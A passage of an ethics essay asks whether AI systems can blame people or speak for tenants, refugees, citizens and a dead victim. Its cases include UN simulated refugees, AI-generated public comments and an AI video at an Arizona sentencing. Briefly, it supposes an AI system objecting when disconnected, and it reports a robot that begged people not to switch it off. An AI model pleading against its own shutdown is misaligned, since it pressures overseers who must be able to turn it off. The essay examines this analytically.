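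A critic doesn't need to have something to lose, though. A neighbour who is emigrating tomorrow can blame the landlord tonight, even though he will never be able to make her regret it, but she has to accept that she owes him an explanation if she is wrong. An AI system that wrongly accused him could, in principle, also give its evidence, withdraw the accusation, correct it with anyone else it had told, and check the tenant's messages before accusing anybody again. This would amount to accepting responsibility if the system did it because it recognised the landlord's claim. Otherwise, the system would only be following a complaints procedure.

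### Being open to blame and being entitled to blame

People already get angry with machines, and Altehenger and Menges think this can be sensible. They consider a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who blames the car stands up for her own safety and shows bystanders what she cares about. She may also start a useful argument with others about how cars ought to behave. None of this requires the car to understand her, just as people can protest against slaveholders who died long ago. If engineers built the car to learn from criticism, her blame might also improve its driving.

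They do not think blame can give the car what it deserves, because they reject that aim in general and find it hard to see how blame could harm an AI system. They conclude that we have some reason to extend our practice of blaming to AI, though other reasons could outweigh it. They rightly treat whether the car is *blameworthy* as a separate question, since by Strawson's argument the benefits of blaming the car could not show that it was responsible.

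The pedestrian can therefore be right to blame the car even if the car has no standing to blame her. Suppose she crosses against the lights and a loudspeaker on the car tells her she should be ashamed of herself. The car may be correct, and she may go home ashamed, but she does not owe it an apology. To be entitled to one, the car would have to be able to take her complaints as seriously as it expects her to take its own.

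### A critic that works for the landlord

Even if the boiler system met every requirement so far, the landlord could still reply that the system itself turned the heating off. On Todd's account, the answer to this charge of complicity depends on whether the system really cares about tenants. If it could have refused the order and did not, it resembles Steffen, the commander who gives a terrible order and then blames the guard for obeying. If its designers gave it no way to refuse, it has a better excuse, but then it is harder to believe that it acts on the tenant's claims.

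It is harder to judge whether an AI is being hypocritical because the same model can run in thousands of buildings at once. One copy may be drafting threats to tenants while another reproaches a landlord across town. If all the copies are a single critic, its record includes those threats. If each copy is a separate critic, the one reproaching the landlord may have been started that morning and have no record at all. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list personal identity among the ways artificial persons would differ from us, and they offer no simple rule for counting them.

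Todd's example of Samuel, a shopkeeper who would steal if he could reach a suitable shop, suggests a way to avoid the counting. A copy that would write the threats if its landlord asked is no more committed to treating tenants decently than Samuel is to honesty, even if no landlord has asked yet. An AI system's clean record therefore shows very little about its commitments without evidence of what it would do in other circumstances.

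A system might also criticise the company that trained it. Suppose a developer trains a model to value honesty, and the model objects that the developer has misled its customers. The developer can't dismiss the objection by saying that it instilled the value, just as parents who taught their child not to lie can't dismiss the child's complaint when they lie themselves. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a similar comparison when they consider whether a trained AI has any values of its own. They say that upbringing shapes people's values too, and that what matters is whether someone can later revise them. The comparison is weaker if the developer can retrain the model as soon as it complains, because few parents have that much control over their child's values.

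Training can also protect the developer from its own model's criticism. If a company trained its model to condemn dishonesty in rival firms but never in the company itself, a rival would have good reason to distrust the model's accusations. If the company had arranged for the model to accuse the rival, the rival could also treat the accusation as the company's and point to the company's own record.

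### How people respond when machines criticise them

People may listen to an AI system whatever its standing. In an early experiment described in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had people give orders to a small robot that protested aloud against one of the orders. Some people worked with a humanoid robot and others with a non-humanoid one. The initial results showed no significant difference in how the two groups reacted.

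Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how a robot should respond to an unethical command. An earlier study had relied on a small group of students, so they repeated it with 200 people online. The results again supported what they call bounded proportionality, the idea that a robot should object more strongly to worse commands but use only some of the ways of objecting that humans use with one another. People seem to give a robot less latitude to object than they give each other, though this might only mean that they dislike rude machines.

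PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey of 286 American adults who read ten pairs of explanations of why an action was right or wrong. In each pair, a person had written one explanation and GPT-4, now several generations old, had written the other. The readers thought better of GPT-4's explanations.

Whether a judge is a human or an AI seems to matter less when people are unsure what is right. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a post by researchers on a Springer Nature website, reports two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. Most people rated the refusal close to neutral. In the first experiment, each participant then saw a verdict from either a human or an AI manager, and how readily they accepted it did not differ significantly between the two. In the second, each participant saw two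 opposing verdicts. People preferred the AI's verdict only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. The researchers suggest that approval from a human may have sounded like an endorsement of revenge, but they did not test this.

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found a more consistent preference for AI when its job was only to uphold rules that other people had already settled. An example would be checking a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives.

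That is a good reason to believe what an AI system reports. But a perfect record gave the promiser's aunt no extra standing, and it would give the system none either. These studies all concern whether people accept, prefer or act on what a machine tells them, not whether they are answerable to it. The landlord might do whatever the boiler system said without being answerable to it, and would still owe the tenant a reply even after ignoring all her letters.

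Researchers could find out whether people think a machine has authority by asking participants whether they owed it an apology, or whether they had wronged it by ignoring its objection. The answers would not settle whether the machine actually had authority. A survey of Jamaican planters in 1780, for example, would have been a poor guide to whether the people they enslaved were entitled to make demands of them.

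### The tenant's complaint and the system's own

If the boiler system did belong to the moral community, it would have only the neighbour's authority. It could blame the landlord in its own name, but it could not settle the tenant's claim or forgive him for what he did to her. Similarly, an AI system that had read all Stephanie's messages could not use its membership to release the promiser. Even if it predicted perfectly that she would release him, she would not yet have done so. Since representative authority covers only the attitude of blame, the landlord could accept that the system was entitled to its indignation and still think it was not entitled to write to him.

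Suppose the landlord is so annoyed by the message that he disconnects the system, and it objects. It would then be claiming individual authority, as the party he had wronged. Its membership of the moral community would let it complain, but the complaint would be sound only if he owed *it* something. An infant can be wronged but cannot complain, whereas an AI system might be able to hold people to account even though hardly anything they did to it would wrong it.

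Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a system with both of Rawls's moral powers would have claims of its own, because other people could help or obstruct its pursuit of its ends. In Rawls's phrase, it would be a "self-authenticating" source of valid claims, so it would not have to prove how strongly it felt about them. But they doubt that it should simply receive human rights. Artificial persons would differ from us in what it takes for them to survive, for example, since disconnecting a system that can be restarted unchanged is not much like killing a human.

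*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) separates the ability to make moral choices from the entitlement to moral consideration. It would base consideration on the relationships people form with AI systems, because nobody can verify whether the systems are conscious. One of its cases is Replika, an AI companion app whose users' mental health suffered when the company changed the companions' personalities. That harm gives the company a strong reason to treat its users better, but it does not show that anyone wronged the companions. Under May's conditions, a duty is owed to a being only if the reason for it comes from the value of the being itself, and the users' grief is not a reason of that kind.

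People can be moved by a machine that pleads for itself. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes an experiment in which people worked with a small robot called Nao and then had to switch it off, while some of the robots begged them not to. Thirteen people left the robot on, and another thirty took twice as long on average to switch it off as people whose robots had said nothing. Their hesitation is evidence of how people respond to such pleas, but not of what they owed Nao. Even if Nao had been right to object, that would not have given it a say in other people's moral claims, such as whether a tenant should forgive her landlord.

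## AI systems that speak for living people

An AI system can help a tenant complain even if it has no standing of its own, just as a letter can. Suppose she tells an app that her heating has been off since Monday. The app could write to the landlord in words she has read and approved. It could negotiate with him within limits she has set. It could predict what she, or tenants like her, would say, and present the prediction to the landlord or the council. Or it could send the landlord its own opinion of what he has done.

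The landlord might read much the same message in every case, but its effect on the tenant's claim would differ.

| What the AI does | Which of the tenant's acts it could perform | Whose authority it would use | What would cut its link to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays words she approved | Anything she could do by letter, including waiving the repair or telling the landlord she forgives him | Hers | She never approved the words, or she has no way to correct them |
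| Acts as her agent | Demand repair, waive it or settle within her limits, but not forgive | Hers, as far as she delegated it | She never authorised it, she can't dismiss it, or nobody answers to her for its mistakes |
| Simulates what she would say | Report the wrong, if it has the facts | None | It has no link unless she authorises it to act for her |
| Objects in its own voice | Report the wrong, and blame the landlord if it belongs to the moral community | Its own, if it has any | It has no link, and it misleads him if it writes as though it had one |

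### Words the tenant has approved

An app that relays a tenant's complaint may greatly improve it, for example by citing a housing regulation she had never heard of or suggesting that she ask for compensation as well as a repair. The complaint is still hers if she understands the letter and wants to send it. People have long signed letters that a solicitor or a more literate neighbour wrote for them. If she taps "send" without reading the letter, the landlord can usually rely on it until she corrects it, as he could if she had signed a paper letter without reading it.

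Eli Karetny, who teaches at Baruch College in New York, told a Carnegie Council event in April 2026 that his students' essays had become very good and all sounded the same. When he presses the students, they insist that the thought was theirs and the AI only expressed it better. The tenant could say the same about her request for compensation, and she would have a good case, since people often find out what they want to ask for when someone suggests it. If fifty tenants use the same app and all their letters mention mould, the council owes each of them a reply, because each has complained. But it should hesitate to conclude that all fifty have found mould, since the app may have suggested it.

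### An AI as agent or trustee

An app that acts as the tenant's agent might accept an offer from the landlord before the tenant has seen it. Lawyers have discussed whether a machine could exercise this sort of discretion since Solum (1992) asked, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who holds and manages property for someone else's benefit.

He imagined a program taking over a trustee's job in three stages. At first it buys shares and pays the beneficiaries, while a human trustee makes the important decisions. Then people who set up trusts start telling the trustee to follow the program's advice, because it invests better than she does. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, perhaps to save her fee or because human trustees occasionally embezzle.

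One objection is that a program could not be responsible for its mistakes. Solum answered that it could insure itself against claims for carelessness, possibly more cheaply than a human could. Deliberate wrongdoing is harder, because a court can't put a program in prison. If punishment is meant to deter trustees from stealing, a program that can't steal doesn't need it, though Solum admitted in a note that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. If punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it hardly makes sense to punish a program.

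The other objection is that a program would lack judgement. Suppose a trust requires its trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolutionary government refuses to honour them. A sensible trustee would stop buying, but Solum imagined a program that kept going because the price was low. Trustees must also be fair to both a beneficiary who needs income now and another who will inherit the capital, and they must know when to settle a lawsuit. Solum pointed out that human trustees often get such judgements wrong too.

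A program acting as trustee could hand decisions about unexpected events, fairness and litigation to a human, but then the human might seem to be the real trustee. Solum compared the program to a friend who agrees to run a simple trust on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is a lawsuit. If nobody ever sues, the friend was the trustee throughout. However, he found no sign that the law recognised trustees for simple trusts only. An AI would therefore have to be competent to handle all three kinds of decision before it could be a trustee.

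The objection about judgement has lost much of its force since 1992. Current models can easily recognise that a revolution has made a bond worthless, which he thought was far beyond the programs of his time. The objection about responsibility has held up better. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of experts signed a letter condemning the idea, and later EU proposals dropped it. The legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White think the law should treat programs as agents with duties to the people they act for. A 2006 restatement of American agency law instead treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

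*Tool or Colleague?* sides with the instrument view and quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that nothing could be treated as both a tool and a colleague. For the tenant, though, a tool may be enough. She could tell the landlord that she will accept £200 if a coin lands heads. If it does, the matter is settled, although the coin has no authority over anybody. She could likewise tell him that she will accept whatever settlement her app reaches. The app would not need to be a person, because she would have decided in advance to let its output count.

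Solum's problem is more serious when the claimant did not choose the machine, as with an infant beneficiary or a tenant in a coma. Insurance can replace the money that a bad guardian loses, but an insurer can't explain to the tenant, when she wakes up, why her claim was settled for £50. A program that can't explain this to her and accept her complaint should at most advise a guardian who can.

Even a tenant who chose the app that negotiates with her landlord needs someone to complain to if it concedes too much, as she could have complained to her brother if he had negotiated for her. If the company behind the app has disclaimed all responsibility, she will have no one to hold accountable, and the landlord may still be entitled to keep the bargain.

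### A simulated refugee and a simulated combatant

In May 2025, the United Nations University published an experiment with AI systems that spoke for people who had not authorised them. Albrecht, in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, describes two characters that anyone could talk to online, neither of which represents a particular person. "Ask Amina" simulates a middle-aged woman in the Metche refugee camp in Chad, which mostly houses Masalit people who fled the war in Darfur. "Ask Abdalla" simulates a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan.

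The team built both as video avatars with HeyGen, a commercial service that runs on OpenAI's language models. A general model has little information about life in Metche, so the team gave each character its own library. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and the model uses them to answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A separate AI system, which Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent", assembled the libraries from dozens of surveys and reports about refugees and combatants, along with folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums.

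To test Amina, the team asked it 20 questions from four surveys that its library did not contain. Albrecht marked an answer correct if it matched the most common answer among the people surveyed. Amina got 16 right. One mistake was saying that it had been to school, when 77 per cent of the women surveyed had not.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Amina got eight of the twelve yes-or-no questions right, while answering "yes" every time would have got ten right. Two of the other questions nearly repeated earlier ones, such as whether most of the refugees were women and children. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that Amina might answer differently if asked again.

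The marking scheme also treats the majority's answer as the only correct one. In one survey, 58 per cent of people had borrowed money, so "yes" was the correct answer, even though many refugees had not borrowed. A character that gave the majority answer to every question would score 100 per cent, but it might not resemble anyone in the camp.

Albrecht assessed a practice negotiation with Abdalla rather than scoring him. In it, Abdalla discussed letting aid convoys reach the city of El Fasher and proposed joint inspection teams. Albrecht suggests that diplomats could rehearse with such a character before meeting a real commander. Aid workers could question Amina when fighting or disease kept them out of a camp, and use the answers to make a quick case to donors. Simulated members of opposing groups could also discuss a policy before anyone tried it.

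Rehearsal is the least troubling of these uses, because a diplomat practicing with Abdalla knows that his offer of joint inspections commits nobody. This is easier to forget in the conversation the team staged between the two characters. When Amina said that Abdalla should act on his words, Albrecht described this as holding Abdalla accountable, although no real refugee had complained and no real commander had to answer for anything.

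Making a case to donors is riskier. Asked which of education, nutrition or medical care was the biggest challenge for children in the camp, Amina chose education. Albrecht marked this correct because a survey had found that 83 per cent of children had no access to school. That figure doesn't show whether their parents would rather have a school than a clinic. Donors who relied on Amina's answer could easily think the refugees had set a priority when nobody had asked them to choose.

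*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports a more basic objection from mediators, aid workers and development experts at a workshop to introduce the characters. They said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones could tell their own stories. Others feared that the characters would play down real suffering and leave decision-makers further from the people concerned. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* notes that the UN itself considers the dehumanisation of refugees a major problem.

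Albrecht argues in his defence that without the characters, aid agencies would sometimes have no information at all, because a survey would be too dangerous or too slow. Interviewing people in West Africa during the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 was both. Even where surveys are possible, the interpreters often have no training, and refugees may tell an outsider who controls their food whatever seems likely to help. The people who need aid most may never join a focus group. A simulation costs little and could help aid workers write better questions or spot answers that look wrong.

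He also recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur have real power to approve Amina, change it or direct how it develops. In *AI Agents in Global Governance*, an article published the same month, Albrecht (2025) accepted that taking part in decisions is a right in itself, as well as a way to improve them. He wants the communities concerned to be able to opt out.

This is a sensible defence of Amina as a source of information, although the test gives little reason yet to rely on the character. The safeguards do less to make Amina a representative. A refugee organisation's approval of the character in May doesn't cover what Amina tells a donor in December, and the organisation would also need authority from the people in the camp. A woman in Metche also can't opt out of a simulation she has never heard of.

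### Comments in the names of real people

Amina is openly fictional, but other campaigns have submitted objections in the names of real people who knew nothing about them. In 2017, before today's language models existed, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, and that millions of those used real people's names without their consent.

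In a more recent case, in June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It expected the fees to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, although an agenda item normally attracts a handful of comments at most. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant had used the platform to run the campaign. When the agency's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached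 four more people, who all said they had not sent emails. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

Nobody has established how many of the emails lacked consent, or how much of their text AI wrote. The seven denials from nine people may overstate the problem, because people who are surprised to hear about an email may be more likely to reply. Similar complaints arose in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an industry coalition used Speak4, another platform with AI tools, to email the local air regulator. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign* (2026) reports that residents there found messages in their names that they had never written or authorised. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have since asked California's attorney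 general to investigate the Southern California campaign.

Some of the emails may have contained good arguments, such as the cost of rewiring an old house for an electric heater. The board should consider such an argument whoever wrote it, but only needs to read it once. The number of emails mattered because each one seemed to show that another resident had decided to object. If a resident had not decided to object, the email was false in that respect, even if every statement in it about heaters was true.

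The objection sent in her name would have been false even if the sender had guessed her opinion correctly. She might dislike the fees but not enough to oppose them, or she might prefer to stay out of a dispute that divides her neighbours. She also couldn't withdraw an objection she didn't know about. Residents can now look for their names on a website called *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, but finding a name there doesn't withdraw an email the board has already counted.

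Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes the people who came to the hearing as real humans, as far as the writer could tell. They included experts, business interests and "gadflies", with people on both sides. Board members could ask any of them what they meant, and anyone who was misunderstood could say so.

### A simulation that is never wrong

A defender of simulation can object that all these cases involve bad predictions or deception. Suppose, then, that the landlord has an honestly labelled simulation of his tenant that is never wrong about what she would say. On Monday he uses it to find out whether she would accept £300 for her week without heating, and it correctly predicts that she would. At first, it is hard to see what he would gain by asking her.

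He would gain no information by asking her. He might even learn more from the simulation, since she may be too frightened of him to admit how cold she has been. He can use it to find out which repairs matter most to her, or what an apology should cover, without disturbing her.

However, the simulation cannot settle her claim, even though it correctly predicted that she would have accepted £300 on Monday. Suppose the landlord does nothing more, and by Friday the tenant has talked to her neighbours and wants £500. If she had accepted £300 on Monday, it would be too late for her to ask for more. But nobody put the offer to her, so she is still free to ask.

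An agent can settle a person's claim without accurately predicting what that person would accept. Suppose a tenant sends her brother to bargain with her landlord. He could bind her to a deal she would have refused, because she chose to send him. She could give an AI simulation of herself the same authority by telling the landlord to treat its answers as hers. It would then be her agent even if it predicted her answers poorly.

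Suppose a landlord consults an accurate simulation of his tenant and does whatever it predicts she would ask. She would have warm rooms and no reason to complain, but only as long as he kept consulting it. The arrangement would also work badly whenever she would give in to pressure. If she is frightened, the simulation will predict that she would drop her claim if he threatened to evict her. He could take this as permission to leave the heating off without making the threat. If he had actually threatened her, she could at least say afterwards that he had forced her to drop the claim.

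Accurate predictions are most useful to someone who already has authority. If the tenant is in a coma, her guardian should want to know whether she would sue the landlord, and a good simulation might be his best evidence. But he would still have to settle the claim himself.

Simulating a whole group adds a further difficulty, because a majority's consent doesn't by itself bind everyone else. Suppose a system correctly predicts that 51 of the 100 tenants in a building would accept £50 each and the other 49 would not. The prediction is useful to the council, but the system can't accept the money for the 49. The tenants could agree to be bound by a majority, but they would have to make that decision themselves. They might also change their minds after talking to each other. This is one reason to worry about debates held entirely between people's "digital twins", which, according to a Carnegie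 Council (2024) article, could deprive people of their agency in shaping society.

Albrecht has since co-founded a company, Dublr, that makes simulated samples of citizens for governments to consult. At the 2026 event, he said that citizens should be able to see how such systems represent them and say "That's not my thought." A right of correction would make the samples more accurate and give people a way to stop others from speaking in their name. But a citizen who leaves her simulation uncorrected may be busy or may not have looked, so her silence would be poor evidence that she had agreed to anything.

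### People who would otherwise go unheard

Strict rules about authorisation could do harm if they made it harder to complain for people who already struggle to. A tenant, for example, might speak little English, be unable to write, or be too ill to spend an hour on the phone. An app that translates what she says, turns it into a letter and reads her the reply could be her only way to make a claim. It would be perverse to treat her letter as less genuine than one from a neighbour who needs no help.

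Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have generated, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter could stop fabricated objections, but it would also stop genuine ones written with AI and let through forgeries written by humans. Agencies need to find out whether the person named on a comment approved it, whatever software they used. Agencies could ask that person to confirm the comment before counting it, by phone or through a local organisation if the person has no email address.

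At the Carnegie Council event, Alexis Crews, a fellow at All Tech Is Human, said she was "not quite sold" on simulating citizens. She asked what would happen to communities whose languages the models had not learned, and whether citizens wanted governments to use their data this way. Albrecht replied that AI translation could help include people who don't speak the majority language.

He is right about translation, but his point better supports relaying people's words than simulating them. The technology behind Amina could translate an aid agency's question for a real woman in Metche and translate her answer back. She could then ask what the agency planned to do about it. The agency would rely less on untrained interpreters and avoid some of the delay and expense that make surveys difficult. This would answer the workshop's objection, which a more accurate Amina could not do.

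If fighting has cut off a refugee camp and nobody can reach the people there, even by phone, an aid agency has to guess what to send, and a well-tested simulation might help it guess better. The agency could reasonably send flour because the simulation predicts that families need it most, but it should ask the refugees when the road reopens. It should not tell its donors that the refugees have asked for flour, and certainly not that they have agreed to smaller rations.

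## The AI video of a dead victim in an Arizona court

Nobody could ask Christopher Pelkey whether he forgave the man who shot him, whereas an aid agency can ask refugees what they want once the road reopens. On November 13, 2021, Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, and Gabriel Horcasitas were both stopped at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. According to CBS News' *Man murdered in 2021 "speaks" at killer's sentencing hearing*, Pelkey got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's car when Horcasitas shot him.

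Horcasitas said he had acted in self-defence. A first jury found him guilty, but the verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

### The sentencing hearing

Pelkey's older sister, Stacey Wales, had spent two years listing things to say at the sentencing. She also collected 48 statements from people who had known him, as Kim (2025) reports in *After an Arizona man was shot*. But when she sat down to write her own statement, she got stuck. She had not forgiven Horcasitas and didn't want to say she had. She could easily imagine her brother saying he had, though, so she wrote a script for him.

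Stacey Wales wrote the script, and her husband, Tim Wales, and their business partner, Scott Yentzer, had a few days to turn it into a video. They used AI tools to produce Pelkey's face and voice from a short recording of him and the photograph from his funeral. They trimmed his beard because the software had trouble with it, and they added a laugh.

Ten people spoke at the hearing on May 1, 2025, and Wales went last. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) describes how Wales told the court that she kept thinking about what her brother would have said, and then played the video, which lasted nearly four minutes and included some real footage of him. Pelkey's likeness introduced itself as a version of him recreated through AI and thanked the people who had come. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and then said,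 "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, was surprised but did not object. Arizona lets victims present their statements in almost any form and does not make them show the defence anything beforehand, so he thought he had no grounds.

Judge Todd Lang told the family that he loved the video and that the forgiveness felt genuine. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes his remarks at length. He reminded them that they had expressed their anger and demanded the maximum sentence, but said "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it" and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

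Lang gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. His sentence was the presumptive term, the starting point under Arizona law, and also the most Lang could impose because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors. But Lang let a sentence of more than two years for endangerment run at the same time. Prosecutors had wanted the sentences served one after the other, so Horcasitas would spend less time in prison overall than they had requested.

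### The appeal

Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours. On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. They noted that no Arizona case had previously dealt with an AI depiction of a victim.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments. Horcasitas said that such a lifelike recreation carried "undue emotional weight" and gave the script an authority and authenticity that affected the judge. The state replied that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and it was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read out at the hearing. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In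 Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work and was no different from any other video shown at sentencing.

The appeal judges compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court case. The photographs showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The Supreme Court thought they came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded something that had happened. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that the appeal judges held that the AI video "crossed that line" because it did not reflect actual events. It showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them.

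The judges objected that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice and opinions. The likeness had called the video "a true representation" of who he was, and the judges wrote that no disclaimer could cure the error. They did not object to the real footage, or to the family telling the court what they believed he would have said.

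Lang's remarks suggest that the video's disclaimer helped little. It explained how Pelkey's likeness had been made, but not who had written the words. Everyone in the courtroom knew that Pelkey had been dead for more than three years, and people watch actors play the dead in films without supposing that the dead have spoken. Yet although Lang plainly understood that the family was giving its own view of Pelkey when he said "as you saw it", in the next sentence he talked about what he had heard Pelkey ask for.

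Perhaps the judge was only being kind to a grieving family. Wales told Gault that he spoke for about half an hour, mentioned the video once, and "is unfairly represented with a soundbite". But according to Bot Mutiny, the remarks the appeal judges quoted refer to the video several times.

### How forgiveness could lengthen a sentence

Oddly, the message of forgiveness harmed Lamm, the man it was addressed to. Because he had not objected at the hearing, the appeal judges reviewed the sentence only for fundamental error, a demanding test for mistakes that nobody raised at the time. They admitted that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it "played a role" and concluded that it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

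Soon after the hearing, Lamm had told Martinson that the judge had in effect found three mitigating factors, including Horcasitas's remorse and lack of a criminal record, and could not lawfully find any aggravating ones. Yet the judge imposed the longest sentence available. Lamm inferred that the judge had used the video to cancel out the mitigating factors.

The judge's words partly support this, because he said the forgiveness reflected the character that other speakers had described. The more generous Pelkey seemed, the greater the loss his death would have seemed. Wales had intended something like this. PetaPixel quotes her as saying the family's goal was to make the judge cry and "to bring Chris to life and humanize him".

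But Lang had other reasons to choose the same term. The law made it the starting point, the family had demanded it, and he had read or heard dozens of statements besides the video. Lang had said so much about the video that the appeal judges were entitled to find it contributed to the sentence, but nobody can tell whether he would have given nine years without it.

### Who was speaking

At the hearing, Pelkey himself spoke only in whatever old footage the family included. Wales chose the words for the AI video, and her husband and Yentzer made it look as though her brother was saying them. If anyone made a claim on Horcasitas or the court through the video, it was therefore Wales.

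She was legally entitled to make one. The Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists "S. W." and two other people under the heading "Crime Victim", with their own lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, who represented Wales. They formally asserted their constitutional rights as victims in August 2025 and filed a brief separate from the state's in May 2026. Wales had lost her brother, and Arizona treated her as a victim in her own right, so she did not need his place in the case to be heard.

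The legal scholar Kovarsky thinks this arrangement hides a problem. In *The Victims' Rights Mismatch*, he points out that American law gives the same bundle of rights to everyone it calls a victim. Those rights are easiest to justify for living victims, who can say what the offender did to them. When the victim is dead, relatives and estates take over the rights. Kovarsky allows that dead people may keep some enforceable rights, but he says these cannot reasonably include a right to express themselves or to confront the offender, both of which Pelkey's likeness seemed to do.

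*Should a murder victim have rights in the criminal justice process*, a reply to Kovarsky, defends the role of victims' representatives. Taking part may help a family heal, and representatives can help a judge set the right compensation and can make an offender understand the full impact of his crime. These are good reasons to let Wales speak, but she could do all of this as herself. Healing is probably the strongest reason to use the likeness. Wales's teenage son thanked her for letting him hear from his uncle one last time, and she told Kim that making the video had given her the strength to look at old photographs again. But the family could have had those benefits by watching the video at home, where it could not affect anyone's sentence.

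It is harder to say whether the video wronged Pelkey. Melanie Foote, who works for Kentucky's public defenders, told Martinson that using a dead person's likeness without consent might victimise them again. Wales thought she was giving a voice to someone who had lost the chance to speak. The appeal did not settle this, because Horcasitas brought it and the judges had to decide what was fair to him.

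### Forgiveness that nobody gave

Wales deliberately left out of the script any statement that Pelkey forgives Horcasitas. She told Martinson she was confident her brother would have said it, but she "wasn't going to make him do that", because forgiving was a choice he would have had to make himself. The philosophers reserve forgiveness to the victim for a very similar reason.

Wales had tried to keep an act of forgiveness out of the script, but people still heard one. The judge spoke of "his obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas", Gattuso called the video a message of forgiveness, and Gault wrote that the avatar forgives its killer. This is understandable, because if a man who had survived a shooting looked at his attacker in court and said that he believed in forgiveness, the attacker could reasonably take himself to be forgiven. If the man's sister told the court that he had always believed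 in forgiveness, she would be describing his character, which would leave open whether he had forgiven this particular person.

The judge also took the likeness's not asking for the maximum sentence as restraint on Pelkey's part, and contrasted it with the family's demand for the maximum. A living victim who addresses the court without asking for the maximum has probably decided not to, but Pelkey had made no such decision. Wales did not have the likeness ask for any particular sentence because, she said, she didn't know how many years her brother would have wanted, though she believed he would have wanted some.

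Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, doubts that anyone could have known what Pelkey would say. She told Martinson that a violent crime can change people's lifelong beliefs. Some supporters of the death penalty have turned against it after someone they loved was murdered. A man who believed in forgiveness might have found that he could not forgive his own killer. She is right that this makes the script less reliable. But even if Wales had been certain that Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas, that would not mean he had actually done so.

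Wales could have forgiven Horcasitas for what he did to *her*. On MacLachlan's view, she could perhaps also have forgiven him in her own name for killing her brother. She was not ready to do either. The hearing left Horcasitas in much the same position as the unfaithful husband whose bartender tells him that he is forgiven. The judge told the court that he knew Horcasitas could appreciate the forgiveness. If Horcasitas took comfort from it, he was relying on forgiveness that neither Pelkey nor his sister had given him.

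If Pelkey had left a letter forgiving whoever might one day kill him, the forgiveness would have been his own, and a machine could have relayed it just as it can relay a living tenant's words. Sellitti suggested that the family could have had the likeness read something Pelkey really wrote. Pelkey's brother did read out something Pelkey had written, and nobody at the hearing was likely to mistake the brother for the author. The video, however, presented another person's words in Pelkey's voice.

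### The same script in his sister's voice

Wales intends to read the script aloud herself at the new hearing, along with her original statement. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault. She believes this would be lawful, and the appeal judges' reasoning seems to leave room for it, since they objected to the video for presenting her belief about what he would say in his own voice. In early October 2026 the hearing still had no firm date, but the same judge was due to pass sentence. No resentencing or further appeal seems to have followed by the start of December.

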